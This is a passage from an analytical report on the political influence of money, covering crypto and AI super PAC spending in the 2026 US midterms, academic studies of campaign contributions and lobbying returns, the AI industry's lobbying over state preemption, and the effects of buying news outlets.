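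Seven weeks later Brown ran again in Ohio and won the special election for the seat JD Vance had left to become vice president. Crypto super PACs spent more than $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million opposing Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). That was the most the industry had ever spent on one race, and nearly five times as much as it spent on any other in that cycle.

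On the assumption used above, $64 million would have moved the margin towards Husted by 0.5 to 4 points. A modest national swing to the Democrats could easily hide an effect of that size, so the money may have won Husted more votes than it won Moreno in 2024. Legislators are unlikely to do this calculation, though. After the 2024 result, Coinbase's chief executive said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", but Sherrod Brown, whose defeat that year was the best example, is now back in the Senate.

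The industry did have some successes. It spent $13.5 million in Nebraska against Dan Osborn, an independent who came unexpectedly close to unseating Pete Ricketts, a Republican ally on the Banking Committee. In Kentucky it spent nearly $8 million to help Andy Barr win the Republican Senate primary, and he won the seat in November.

### Why a 92% win rate means little

After the midterms, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the competitive races from those in which Fairshake's candidate was already the clear or likely favourite. White's *Election results* counts a general election as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or as only leaning to one side. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical network whose advertising has no effect. It backs the same 74 favourites,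 who all win, and its candidates win half of the other 18 races.

| | Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, as favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Fairshake, competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Fairshake, all races | 92 | 84 | 91% |
| Network with no effect | 92 | 83 | 90% |

White's totals differ from Fairshake's by one race and two wins, which is too little to change the conclusion that Fairshake did about as well as a network with no effect on the results would have done.

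A poor record in competitive races doesn't prove failure either. A donor who wants to change who holds office should spend on candidates who would otherwise lose narrowly, and many of them will still lose. Dollar totals can also mislead. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported losing campaigns, but Ohio accounts for most of that.

Crypto super PACs did better in primaries, where voters are probably easier to persuade, than in general elections. They spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of it on the winning side. Fairshake entered four competitive general elections and won only in Nebraska. It also lost some expensive primaries, including in Illinois, where it spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from becoming the Democratic candidate for Senate. Stratton won the primary and then the seat.

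### The two AI networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it wants light regulation and federal preemption, meaning national AI rules that override state laws. It copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it, Josh Vlasto. Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors, runs issue campaigns. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025.

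Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. Its leaders include two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, and it wants stronger safeguards and a continuing role for state laws. It also has a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, that does not disclose its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026, and most news outlets assumed that the money would pay for campaigning. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later reported that the terms of the gift forbade this, and that the confusion had probably helped Public First by making it look like a credible counterweight.

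Anthropic's gift may still have helped by covering other costs, which would leave more of the nonprofit's remaining money for elections. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, but the public can't tell whose money it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly gave $1 million of his own to the lead super PAC.

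Both networks have announced totals much larger than the sums they reported spending on candidates. Part of the gap arises because nonprofits can run advertisements that name a candidate and not report their donors, as long as the advertisements avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat" (NOTUS, 2026). Three further counts come from *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026), *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

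| Amount | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 million | Leading the Future's own fundraising total, with nonprofits | July–December 2025 | NOTUS |
| $50.3 million | Receipts in its lead super PAC's federal filing | July–December 2025 | NOTUS |
| Over $140 million | Its own fundraising total, with affiliates | To April 2026 | Axios |
| $80.8 million | Receipts of its super PACs in federal filings | 2026 cycle | Citation Needed |
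| $37.3 million | Its independent expenditures, in 50 races | 2026 cycle | Citation Needed |
| Over $80 million | Public First Action's own fundraising total | To June 2026 | Axios |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending in primaries | 2026 cycle | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending, in 68 House and Senate contests | 2026 cycle | Stan |

### New York's 12th District

Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores as Fairshake had targeted Porter. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. By February 2026 Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The Brennan Center, a policy institute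 at New York University, found that the two groups' advertisements covered immigration and health care but not AI.

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores, more than a fifth of its candidate spending for the cycle. Estimates of the spending on his side range from $13 million to $19 million. Sledge reports that the two main networks spent $21.3 million combined, which implies about $13 million from Public First. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. The $19 million figure, from Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, covers all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules.

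On 23 June Bores lost by a few thousand votes to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39%. No AI network had spent much to elect Lasher, but the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either.

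Leading the Future therefore defeated Bores but gained almost nothing in policy, and it did not celebrate. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash had lifted him close to victory. Calvin supports Bores, and many candidates in crowded primaries start in single digits. But the attacks made Bores nationally known and gave Public First a reason to spend heavily on him. Public First outspent Leading the Future and still failed to elect its best-known champion.

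The spending on the race was also meant to influence politicians elsewhere. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input becomes a target. The signal from New York was mixed, because a legislator could conclude that sponsoring an AI law brings $8 million of attacks but even more money in support. Porter had no comparable network of donors who wanted stricter crypto rules to defend her. A week after the primary, Public First Action announced that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers credited to anger at Leading the Future's tactics.

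*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) offers another explanation, which is that Fairshake's method worked because few people care much about crypto, so hardly anyone minded when a candidate gave way on it, whereas Americans are starting to care intensely about AI. This is plausible, but the evidence from mid-2026 is mixed. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. In New York, the presence of a well-funded opponent seems at least as important.

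In other primaries, the two networks' spending may have cancelled out. In an Illinois House district, Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., and Public First's Democratic super PAC spent about $1 million attacking him, according to Fortune (2026). Jackson lost to a third candidate, Donna Miller.

### South Carolina and the national tide

Leading the Future spent more supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, than it spent on any other general-election candidate. The total was $4.1 million in White's count on the morning after the election, $4.8 million according to Stan and $5.2 million in Citation Needed's longer-running tally. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that had last elected a Democratic senator in 1998.

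Elsewhere the AI networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of their spending on candidates had gone to competitive general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the autumn, mainly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. The midterms therefore provide little evidence of what the network could do if it spent all its money.

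By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve competitive races in which AI or crypto super PACs had spent money. By White's count, the super PACs had backed the losing candidate in nine of them, each time a Republican who lost to a Democrat. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, and the incumbent lost. The results follow the national swing so closely that they provide almost no evidence about the advertising's effect.

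Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" has the same problem. A Democratic Congress may well be less friendly to Leading the Future, but most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including some of Public First's own. Democrats also won races that Public First never entered, so its advertising can't explain much of their victory.

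A fairer test would compare the candidates the networks supported with members of the same party in similar seats, but there are too few races for this to work well. If local circumstances typically move results in such seats by four points, an average over twelve races would have a margin of error of more than two points in either direction. Apart from Ohio, most of the sums spent were too small to have an effect that large.

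Candidates in a primary usually belong to the same party, so a national swing toward one party does not explain who wins. Primaries also provide the strongest evidence that Leading the Future influenced results. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in Texas the network concentrated on crowded Republican primaries for open seats. It spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober, a former lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, and paid for nearly half of the advertising for him. One of the advertisements called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI. Gober won the nomination, as did two other candidates the network supported.

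These candidates already agreed with Leading the Future, so the group did not need to change their minds. But its spending may have determined which Republican won a seat that the party was likely to hold for years. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the value of such members depends on which party has the majority and which committees they join. New Republicans in a Democratic House will have little say over either.

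## What contributions and lobbying get from officials in office

An AI company can also try to influence officials already in office. Companies may not give money directly to federal candidates, but their managers can fund a political action committee (PAC), which may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Companies can also hire lobbyists, and US law doesn't limit how much they spend on lobbying. Both look cheap compared with the value of what officials decide, and political scientists have argued about why for fifty years.

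### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in US politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million that year, while hundreds of billions of dollars depended on federal spending and regulation. If donors were buying policy, they were paying far less than it was worth, and competition between them should have driven the price up. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated the puzzle with figures for individual industries.

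| Industry | Contributions in 2000 | Government money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion of contracts in 2000 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion of energy subsidies in 1999 |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion of loans and price supports in 2000 |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion of price supports in a 2002 law |

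In the most extreme case, Thomas Stratmann calculated that a $3,000 contribution from the sugar industry almost guaranteed a legislator's vote for its subsidy in 1985. The subsidy won by 267 votes to 146, and he estimated that it would have lost by 203 to 210 without the contributions. At $3,000 each, the extra 64 votes would have cost $192,000. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years, or about $26,000 for each of those dollars.

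Of the 500 largest US companies, 40% had no PAC. The average PAC contribution was $1,700, when the law allowed $10,000 over a two-year cycle, and only 4% of contributions came near the limit. If contributions had earned sugar producers such a high return, the producers would have given far more, and every other industry would have copied them.

Ansolabehere and his co-authors think companies contribute little because they get little in return. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether PAC contributions change how members of Congress vote. In three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to make legislators less supportive. The positive results are also suspect, because PACs give mainly to legislators who already agree with them. The same problem makes campaign spending look more effective than it is.

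Their own analysis used the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members between 1978 and 1994 for voting its way. A simple comparison suggested that an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs added at most two points to a member's score on a scale of 0 to 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican added more than 30. When they compared each member's votes in years when the member received more corporate money with votes in years when the member received less, the effect disappeared.

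On this view, most donors give because they care who wins, enjoy taking part or have a friend who asked, and don't expect favours in return. About 21 million Americans gave money in the 2000 elections, with an average of around $115 each. Economists call this kind of giving consumption rather than investment, and it should grow with people's incomes. Campaign spending in races for state governor rose roughly in line with personal income from 1976 to 2000, and the size of the state's budget made no difference after adjusting for income. Even top executives at 12 large corporations gave only about 0.05% of their pay.

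This answer is more convincing for 2000 than for 2026. Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that small donors protect politicians from special interests, since a candidate who needs more money can raise it from small donors. In 2000, PACs spent only $20 million on independent expenditures, and there were no super PACs or donors on Musk's scale. A senator can still replace a $5,000 cheque from a corporate PAC quite easily, but would find it much harder to replace $40 million from a super PAC. The old roll-call studies don't cover spending on that scale.

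The puzzle also leaves out corporate charity. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) found that the charitable foundations of large US companies direct some of their giving strategically, as PACs do. They estimate that 6.3% of corporate charity may be politically motivated, an amount two and a half times what the companies' PACs give. Counting this money raises the apparent price of policy somewhat, but not nearly enough to solve the puzzle.

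### What investors think a friendly politician is worth

Besides voting the way a company wants, a politician can, for example, add a line to a long bill or telephone a regulator on its behalf. These favours leave little trace, but if they are common and valuable, investors should pay more for a company's shares when a politician it has supported wins.

In a study summarised in the Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo*, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared the share prices of companies whose candidates barely won with those of companies whose candidates barely lost. Their data covered nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies, and they concentrated on very close races in which a company's PAC had supported only one of the candidates. Winning such a race is close to a matter of luck, so the two groups of companies should otherwise be similar. In the days after the election,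 their shares performed almost identically.

Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), an account of an early version of the study, reports an average share-price gain of 0.05% from a win, which could easily be chance. The final version rules out an average gain above 0.3%. Politicians in close races are rarely the most powerful ones, so the researchers also looked at 119 Senate races in which a betting market tracked each candidate's chances. Share prices did not respond to changes in those chances either.

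The null result doesn't rule out a very good return on donations. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle, so a 0.05% gain in value would be worth $500,000 to it. For a company worth $1 trillion, a gain at the upper limit of 0.3% would be worth $3 billion. The study shows that donations don't usually transform a company's prospects, but it can't establish whether a leading AI company would get its money back.

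Akey (2015), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found a very different result with a similar method. Companies that had given to the winners of close special elections to Congress saw returns 3% higher than companies that had given to the losers, which is ten times the upper limit of the larger study. The benefit was largest when the winner sat on a powerful committee. Special elections happen one at a time, so investors' reactions are easier to isolate, but there are few of them, and a handful of unusual companies could produce the result. I put more weight on the larger study. The event study *Campaign Finance Regulations* is consistent with it, having found that changes in the rules on corporate giving had no apparent effect on the share prices of heavy donors.

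### Donors get better meetings

Contributions seem to buy access. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes an experiment from the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed the offices of 191 House members from one party to ask for a meeting with about a dozen of its local supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called the supporters "local campaign donors", and the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

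About half of the offices in each group agreed to a meeting, but the donors more often met senior people. The member of Congress or the chief of staff joined the meeting in eight of the 64 donor offices (12.5%) and in three of the other 127 (2.4%). With other senior staff included, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. These counts are small, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

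The email did not include the donors' names or any claim that they had supported the member, so someone who has personally made a large donation can presumably expect more. But the experiment provides almost no evidence about policy, because only nine members signed up to support the bill during the study, and they made up the same share of both groups.

Access may also be worth less to an AI company than to CREDO's supporters. The head of a leading AI developer can probably meet most senators without donating, because senators want to know what the company is building. Many think tanks with no PAC and few members also meet regularly with congressional offices. Explaining their access requires looking at what lobbyists do in those meetings.

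### What lobbyists do with access

Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times as much as they gave through PACs. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) sets out three accounts of what such spending achieves.

In the most familiar account, a group offers campaign money in exchange for a legislator's votes. No court will enforce such a bargain, so either side can cheat. The prices also seem implausibly low. One careful study found that farm groups had bought votes on two farm bills by increasing their contributions by $180 and $130. Groups also give most to legislators who already agree with them, whose votes they don't need to buy.

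Another account is that lobbyists persuade legislators by telling them things they don't know, such as how a rule would affect a factory or what voters in a district think about it. But lobbyists have an obvious reason to mislead, and legislators can also ask colleagues, party leaders and their own staff. Persuasion also doesn't explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with close allies.

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying is mostly free labour for legislators who already agree with the lobbyists. Suppose a senator dislikes state AI laws but also cares about farm prices, veterans and a military base at home. Her staff can't work on everything, so they put off AI. A company's lobbyists then bring her a draft amendment, an analysis of its effects and a list of colleagues who might support it. She now introduces an amendment that she would otherwise never have found time for. In economic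 terms, the company has relaxed her budget constraint without changing her preferences.

Legislative subsidy explains why lobbyists visit legislators who already agree with them, and why those legislators welcome a think tank with good analysts even if it has no PAC. Serlin and You (2026) also find that simple exchange fits the evidence on trade policy lobbying badly, and present legislative subsidy as the alternative. Hall and Deardorff allow that exchange and persuasion can happen, but claim that the conditions for them are fairly uncommon.

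If lobbying works by doing free work for allied legislators, it has a limit. A company can't do that work for a legislator who opposes it, and an ally who already spends all week on AI policy has little use for another draft. AI systems that write good legislative text would make this work much cheaper for the company, but also for its opponents and for congressional staff.

Persuasion may matter more in AI than elsewhere, because developers know more about their systems than any official does, and they can appeal to national security. Abiri (2025), a critic of the companies, describes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* how OpenAI and Google told the US government that it was in a race with foreign rivals and that its policies would affect the result. Politicians were making the same argument, so it's hard to know how much difference the companies made.

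*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and more law. This eases the common fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, but the study covers only public submissions, and companies can also make their case in private meetings.

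### The tax break that returned $220 for every dollar

The best-known estimate of what lobbying earns comes from a tax break that Congress passed in 2004. The American Jobs Creation Act temporarily cut the tax that US companies owed on bringing home foreign profits from as much as 35% to 5.25%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, compared the tax that companies saved with what they had spent on lobbying for the break. The companies saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent, a return of 22,000%. The drug company Eli Lilly reported spending $8.52 million on lobbying and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

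The calculation attributes the whole tax break to lobbying. If lobbying had raised the chance of passage from 50% to 60%, the expected return would be a tenth as large, or about $22 per dollar. Any company with foreign profits could use the break whether or not it had lobbied, so a company's savings were not a reward for its own spending.

In *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (2014), Chen, Gunny and Ramanna tried to separate the effect of spending from the tendency of companies with more to gain to lobby more. They used the ideology of the member of Congress to whom each company had historically given most, on the theory that a conservative ally needs less encouragement to cut taxes. They estimated that an extra dollar of lobbying was associated with about $32 of tax savings, which is a seventh of the earlier figure but still a very large return.

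Their account of how the law came about suggests why such returns are rare. Congress had little interest in corporate tax cuts until the World Trade Organization ruled against a US export subsidy and the European Union imposed tariffs in response. Repealing the subsidy would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and companies competed to suggest uses for the money. Lobbyists had not created this opportunity, and ten years later companies were spending heavily to get a second tax holiday, so far without success. Stephen Mazza, one of the researchers behind the $220 figure, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether that return is normal, because the benefits of lobbying are usually impossible to measure.

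Another widely cited paper, *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009), found that companies that lobby more in one year pay lower tax rates in the next. It estimates that 1% more lobbying lowers a company's tax rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Even at the lower figure, a 70% increase in lobbying would eliminate the entire 35% federal rate of the time. The relationship may well be real, but the estimate can hold only for small changes in spending.

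### Small odds and large stakes

Because studies of a single success can't show how often lobbying fails, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) examines all 538 energy policies of certain kinds that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008. Only 45 became law. The energy industry spent about $608 million on lobbying over the two years. Kang estimates that this changed the average policy's chance of passing by just 0.05 percentage points, but that the average return on the spending was still between 137% and 152%.

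The two findings are compatible because the stakes were large. The coal industry and its allies valued the average policy at about $802 million and spent about $292,000 when they lobbied on one. To break even, they needed to change a policy's chances by only 0.04 percentage points. However, Kang's model assumes that companies lobby only when they expect to profit, which partly builds in a positive return.

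The returns fall quickly as spending rises. For a supporter who lobbies alone for a policy that would otherwise have no chance, Kang's estimates give

gain in probability ≈ 0.00000673 × *s*^0.2885

where *s* is the spending in dollars. Ten times the money therefore buys only about twice the effect. The table applies the estimates to a policy worth $500 million. The opponent's figures are for a policy that would otherwise be certain to pass, so both sides appear at their most effective.

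| Spending | Supporter's effect on the odds | Expected benefit | Opponent's effect on the odds | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | $25,000 | 0.120 points | $600,000 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $85,000 | 0.399 points | $2.0 million |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | $250,000 | 1.191 points | $6.0 million |

A supporter who spends $1,000 gets back 25 times that amount, while one who spends $3 million loses most of it. This largely resolves Tullock's puzzle of why political spending is so small relative to the value of the favors it can buy. A company can earn a high return on a small lobbying budget and still have no reason to increase it.

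By these estimates, spending a larger fortune would not help much. If the same curve held at $1 billion, a supporter who spent that much would improve the odds by about 0.27 percentage points, and the policy would have to be worth about $376 billion to justify the expense. This is a long extrapolation, since even $3 million is more than ten times what the coal coalition typically spent on one policy. Someone with $1 billion would also have other uses for it.

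The advantage of opponents over supporters is less certain than it looks in the table. The confidence interval for the opponent who spends $3 million includes zero, and Kang notes that the asymmetry may disappear under a different form of the model. But other research also suggests that resources help opponents more. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues for four years and interviewed people on each side. They found that lobbying generally had little effect. Having more resources than the other side was only modestly associated with success, and mainly for groups defending the status quo.

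Kang summarises several explanations for this. Most proposals die because attention is scarce and nobody important takes them up. A bill also has to clear every stage of the process, so its opponents need to stop it only once. Opponents can always point out that nobody knows what a new policy will do.

Lobbying seems to have mattered more for the climate bill that Congress considered in 2009. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. The economists who did the study, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, estimated that lobbying on all sides cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. That effect is far larger than any in Kang's data, perhaps because the bill was already close to passing and hundreds of companies were involved.

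Kang's method also misses cases where a company persuades legislators never to propose a rule, because it starts with the policies that members of Congress formally proposed. This kind of influence could be important.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter, and 2025 is the last full year on record. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3 million in 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 respectively in 2024. Nvidia's reported spending rose from $640,000 to several million dollars over the same period. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, but much of that was unrelated to AI, as the company has been fighting over privacy, competition and child safety for much longer. These totals exclude state lobbying, advertising and grants to think tanks.

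Spending by the AI developers has grown quickly from a low base, but it is still tiny compared with the value of the policies at stake, which is the puzzle Tullock raised. At its recent rate of profit, Nvidia earns its annual lobbying budget in minutes. Kang's results suggest that companies hold back partly because most of the benefit comes from the first small team of lobbyists. AI companies also disagree with each other, which can weaken their lobbying. When opposing sides lobbied on an energy policy, about 20% of their combined effect cancelled out.

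### The fight over state AI laws

Much of the AI industry has made federal preemption its biggest request of Congress. On 22 May 2025, as Abiri recounts, the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI after very little public debate. The ban was part of a huge tax and spending bill that the Senate could pass with a simple majority, so its supporters did not need any Democratic senators.

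The ban met more resistance in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill. Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and child safety groups objected, and Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

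The margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was with senators. A few days earlier, the ban's supporters had seemed close to a majority, and Cruz himself voted to remove it because by then he had clearly lost. Still, companies with enormous resources had asked a friendly president's party for the ban, in a bill that needed no opposition votes, and did not get it.

Republican leaders tried again in December 2025, when they looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but they failed. The Senate's version of the same bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia lobbied against the act, and the final bill left it out. Baumgartner's findings would lead us to expect both results, because Nvidia needed Congress to do nothing, whereas the supporters of preemption needed it to act.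 However, the White House also opposed the chip rule, so Nvidia's lobbying may not have decided the matter.

The industry got more from the White House. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, put at risk some broadband money for states that had them, and directed officials to draft a national law for Congress. The White House published its recommendations for that law in March 2026. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so companies got much less than they had wanted from Congress.

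It is also unclear how much lobbying influenced the order. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was a technology investor who already favoured preemption. Several AI companies and executives had also given large sums to the president's causes, which makes the effect of ordinary lobbying even harder to isolate. The subsidy theory fits reasonably well, since the companies were helping officials do what those officials already wanted.

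AI companies have mostly weakened state laws rather than prevented them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed. A year later he signed a milder one, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after winning changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Both governors had their own reasons to worry about driving away a valuable industry, but these changes are probably the clearest gains AI companies have made from lobbying.

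In Washington, the status quo works against the companies because state laws stay in force until Congress acts. Since the Senate vote, Leading the Future has tried to make legislators more afraid of voting that way again. Any bill not passed before January 2027 will have to pass two chambers with Democratic majorities. Many Democrats would accept a single national standard but are likely to ask for stricter rules in return. The companies would then have to choose between those rules and fighting state by state.

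## Buying news outlets and online platforms

A newspaper, television network or social media platform has an audience that comes back every day, so its owner may be able to influence people for years. By contrast, most advertisements stop working soon after they stop running, and lobbyists have to start again with every new Congress. The owner can also sell the outlet or platform later, which isn't possible with an advertising campaign.

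To gain political influence by buying a news outlet or online platform, a buyer has to complete the purchase, change the editors or the rules that decide what people see, and keep enough of the audience. The new content then has to change how that audience thinks or votes. Researchers have shown fairly convincingly that owners change content. They know less about the effect on votes, and much of the evidence comes from television before social media.

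### Taking control of an outlet

Buying a large media company takes time because its shareholders must agree and regulators often have to approve the sale. In 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, for $5 billion, according to the Pew Research Center (2011). News Corporation had to offer 67% more than the market price, and some members of the family that had controlled Dow Jones since 1902 still resisted. The table shows how long this and four other purchases took after the parties had agreed on terms.

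| Outlet and buyer | Price | Agreement to completion | A later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal and the rest of Dow Jones, News Corporation | $5 billion | 4 months | Managing editor resigned after 4 months |
| Washington Post, Jeff Bezos | $250 million | 2 months | New policy for opinion pages after 11 years |
| 14 local television stations, Sinclair | $240 million | 4 months | More national and conservative coverage within 4 months |
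| Twitter, Elon Musk | $44 billion | 6 months | Chief executive dismissed the same day |
| Paramount, including CBS, the Ellison family and partners | $8 billion | 13 months | New editor-in-chief at CBS News after 2 months |

Smaller outlets can be much cheaper. The American casino owner Sheldon Adelson bid nearly $5 million for an Israeli newspaper and a news website, though he still needed permission from a court and the antitrust authority (The Forward's *Sheldon Adelson Gets OK To Expand Right Wing Israel Media Empire*).

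A sale can change an outlet before it closes. In April 2025, while Paramount was waiting for federal approval of its sale, the executive producer of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* resigned, saying that he could no longer run it independently. In July Paramount paid $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over the programme, and the government approved the sale about three weeks later. Paramount said the settlement and the approval were unrelated. Still, when a purchase needs government approval, even a buyer seeking political influence gives officials some leverage over coverage.

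### What new owners change

Sinclair, a conservative-leaning broadcaster, already owned well over 150 local television stations when it bought another 14 in September 2017. Two political scientists compared transcripts from the acquired stations with those from competitors in the same cities, before and after the sale. By the end of the year, the acquired stations' share of airtime for national politics had risen by about three percentage points, a quarter of the average level. Much of this increase came from cutting coverage of local politics. To measure slant, the researchers checked whether the stations used phrases more typical of Republicans or of Democrats in Congress. The acquired stations moved to the right by about one standard deviation.

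Some of the change probably came from cutting costs, since a segment made once can run in every city. Sinclair's new stations also spent more time on the scandals around President Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have avoided. In a smaller study of six stations, described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), researchers found no clear conservative shift and less coverage of party politics. The larger study has much more data and a better comparison group, but the disagreement suggests the loss of local news is better established than the conservative slant.

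The amount of politics on the Wall Street Journal's front page changed after the paper changed owners. Archer and Clinton (2017), in *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, classified front-page stories and editorials in the Journal and the New York Times over 27 months. Both papers were covering the same events, so a change in the difference between their coverage is more likely to come from the papers than from the news.

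Before the family agreed to sell in August 2007, 30% of the Journal's front-page stories and 60% of the Times's were about politics. Afterwards, the shares were 47% and 67%. The result was similar when Archer and Clinton left out stories about the 2008 election campaign. The share of the Journal's editorials that were about politics hardly changed relative to the Times's, perhaps because it was already around 80% at both papers.

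Archer and Clinton measured the amount of political coverage, not its slant, so their result doesn't show that the Journal became more conservative. They also counted from August, although News Corporation only took over in December. Pew Research Center's *How Different Is Murdoch’s New Wall Street Journal?* (2008) reported that the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned the following April. More recently, a writer for the Columbia Journalism Review spoke to about fifty current and former staff, many of whom complained that editors soften the tone of political stories and restrict which subjects they cover to suit a conservative readership.

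An AI company might care more about how an outlet covers its business than about the outlet's general slant. Archer and Clinton cite earlier research finding that media companies with a stake in the 1996 Telecommunications Act covered it in ways that suited them. An owner with an interest in AI regulation could do the same, or could keep public attention low by publishing little about the subject, which readers would find harder to notice than biased stories.

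### Keeping the audience and the staff

The audience limits what an owner can do. Earlier research on American newspapers, cited in *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017), found that an owner's politics had little to do with a paper's slant, probably in part because papers have to suit their readers to survive. But audiences can also be quite loyal. Sinclair's newly acquired stations lost only about 600 households per news programme, out of a typical 25,000, a drop that could be due to chance. The stations it had owned for longer had about 7,000 fewer households than their local competitors, although some of them may have been weaker from the start.

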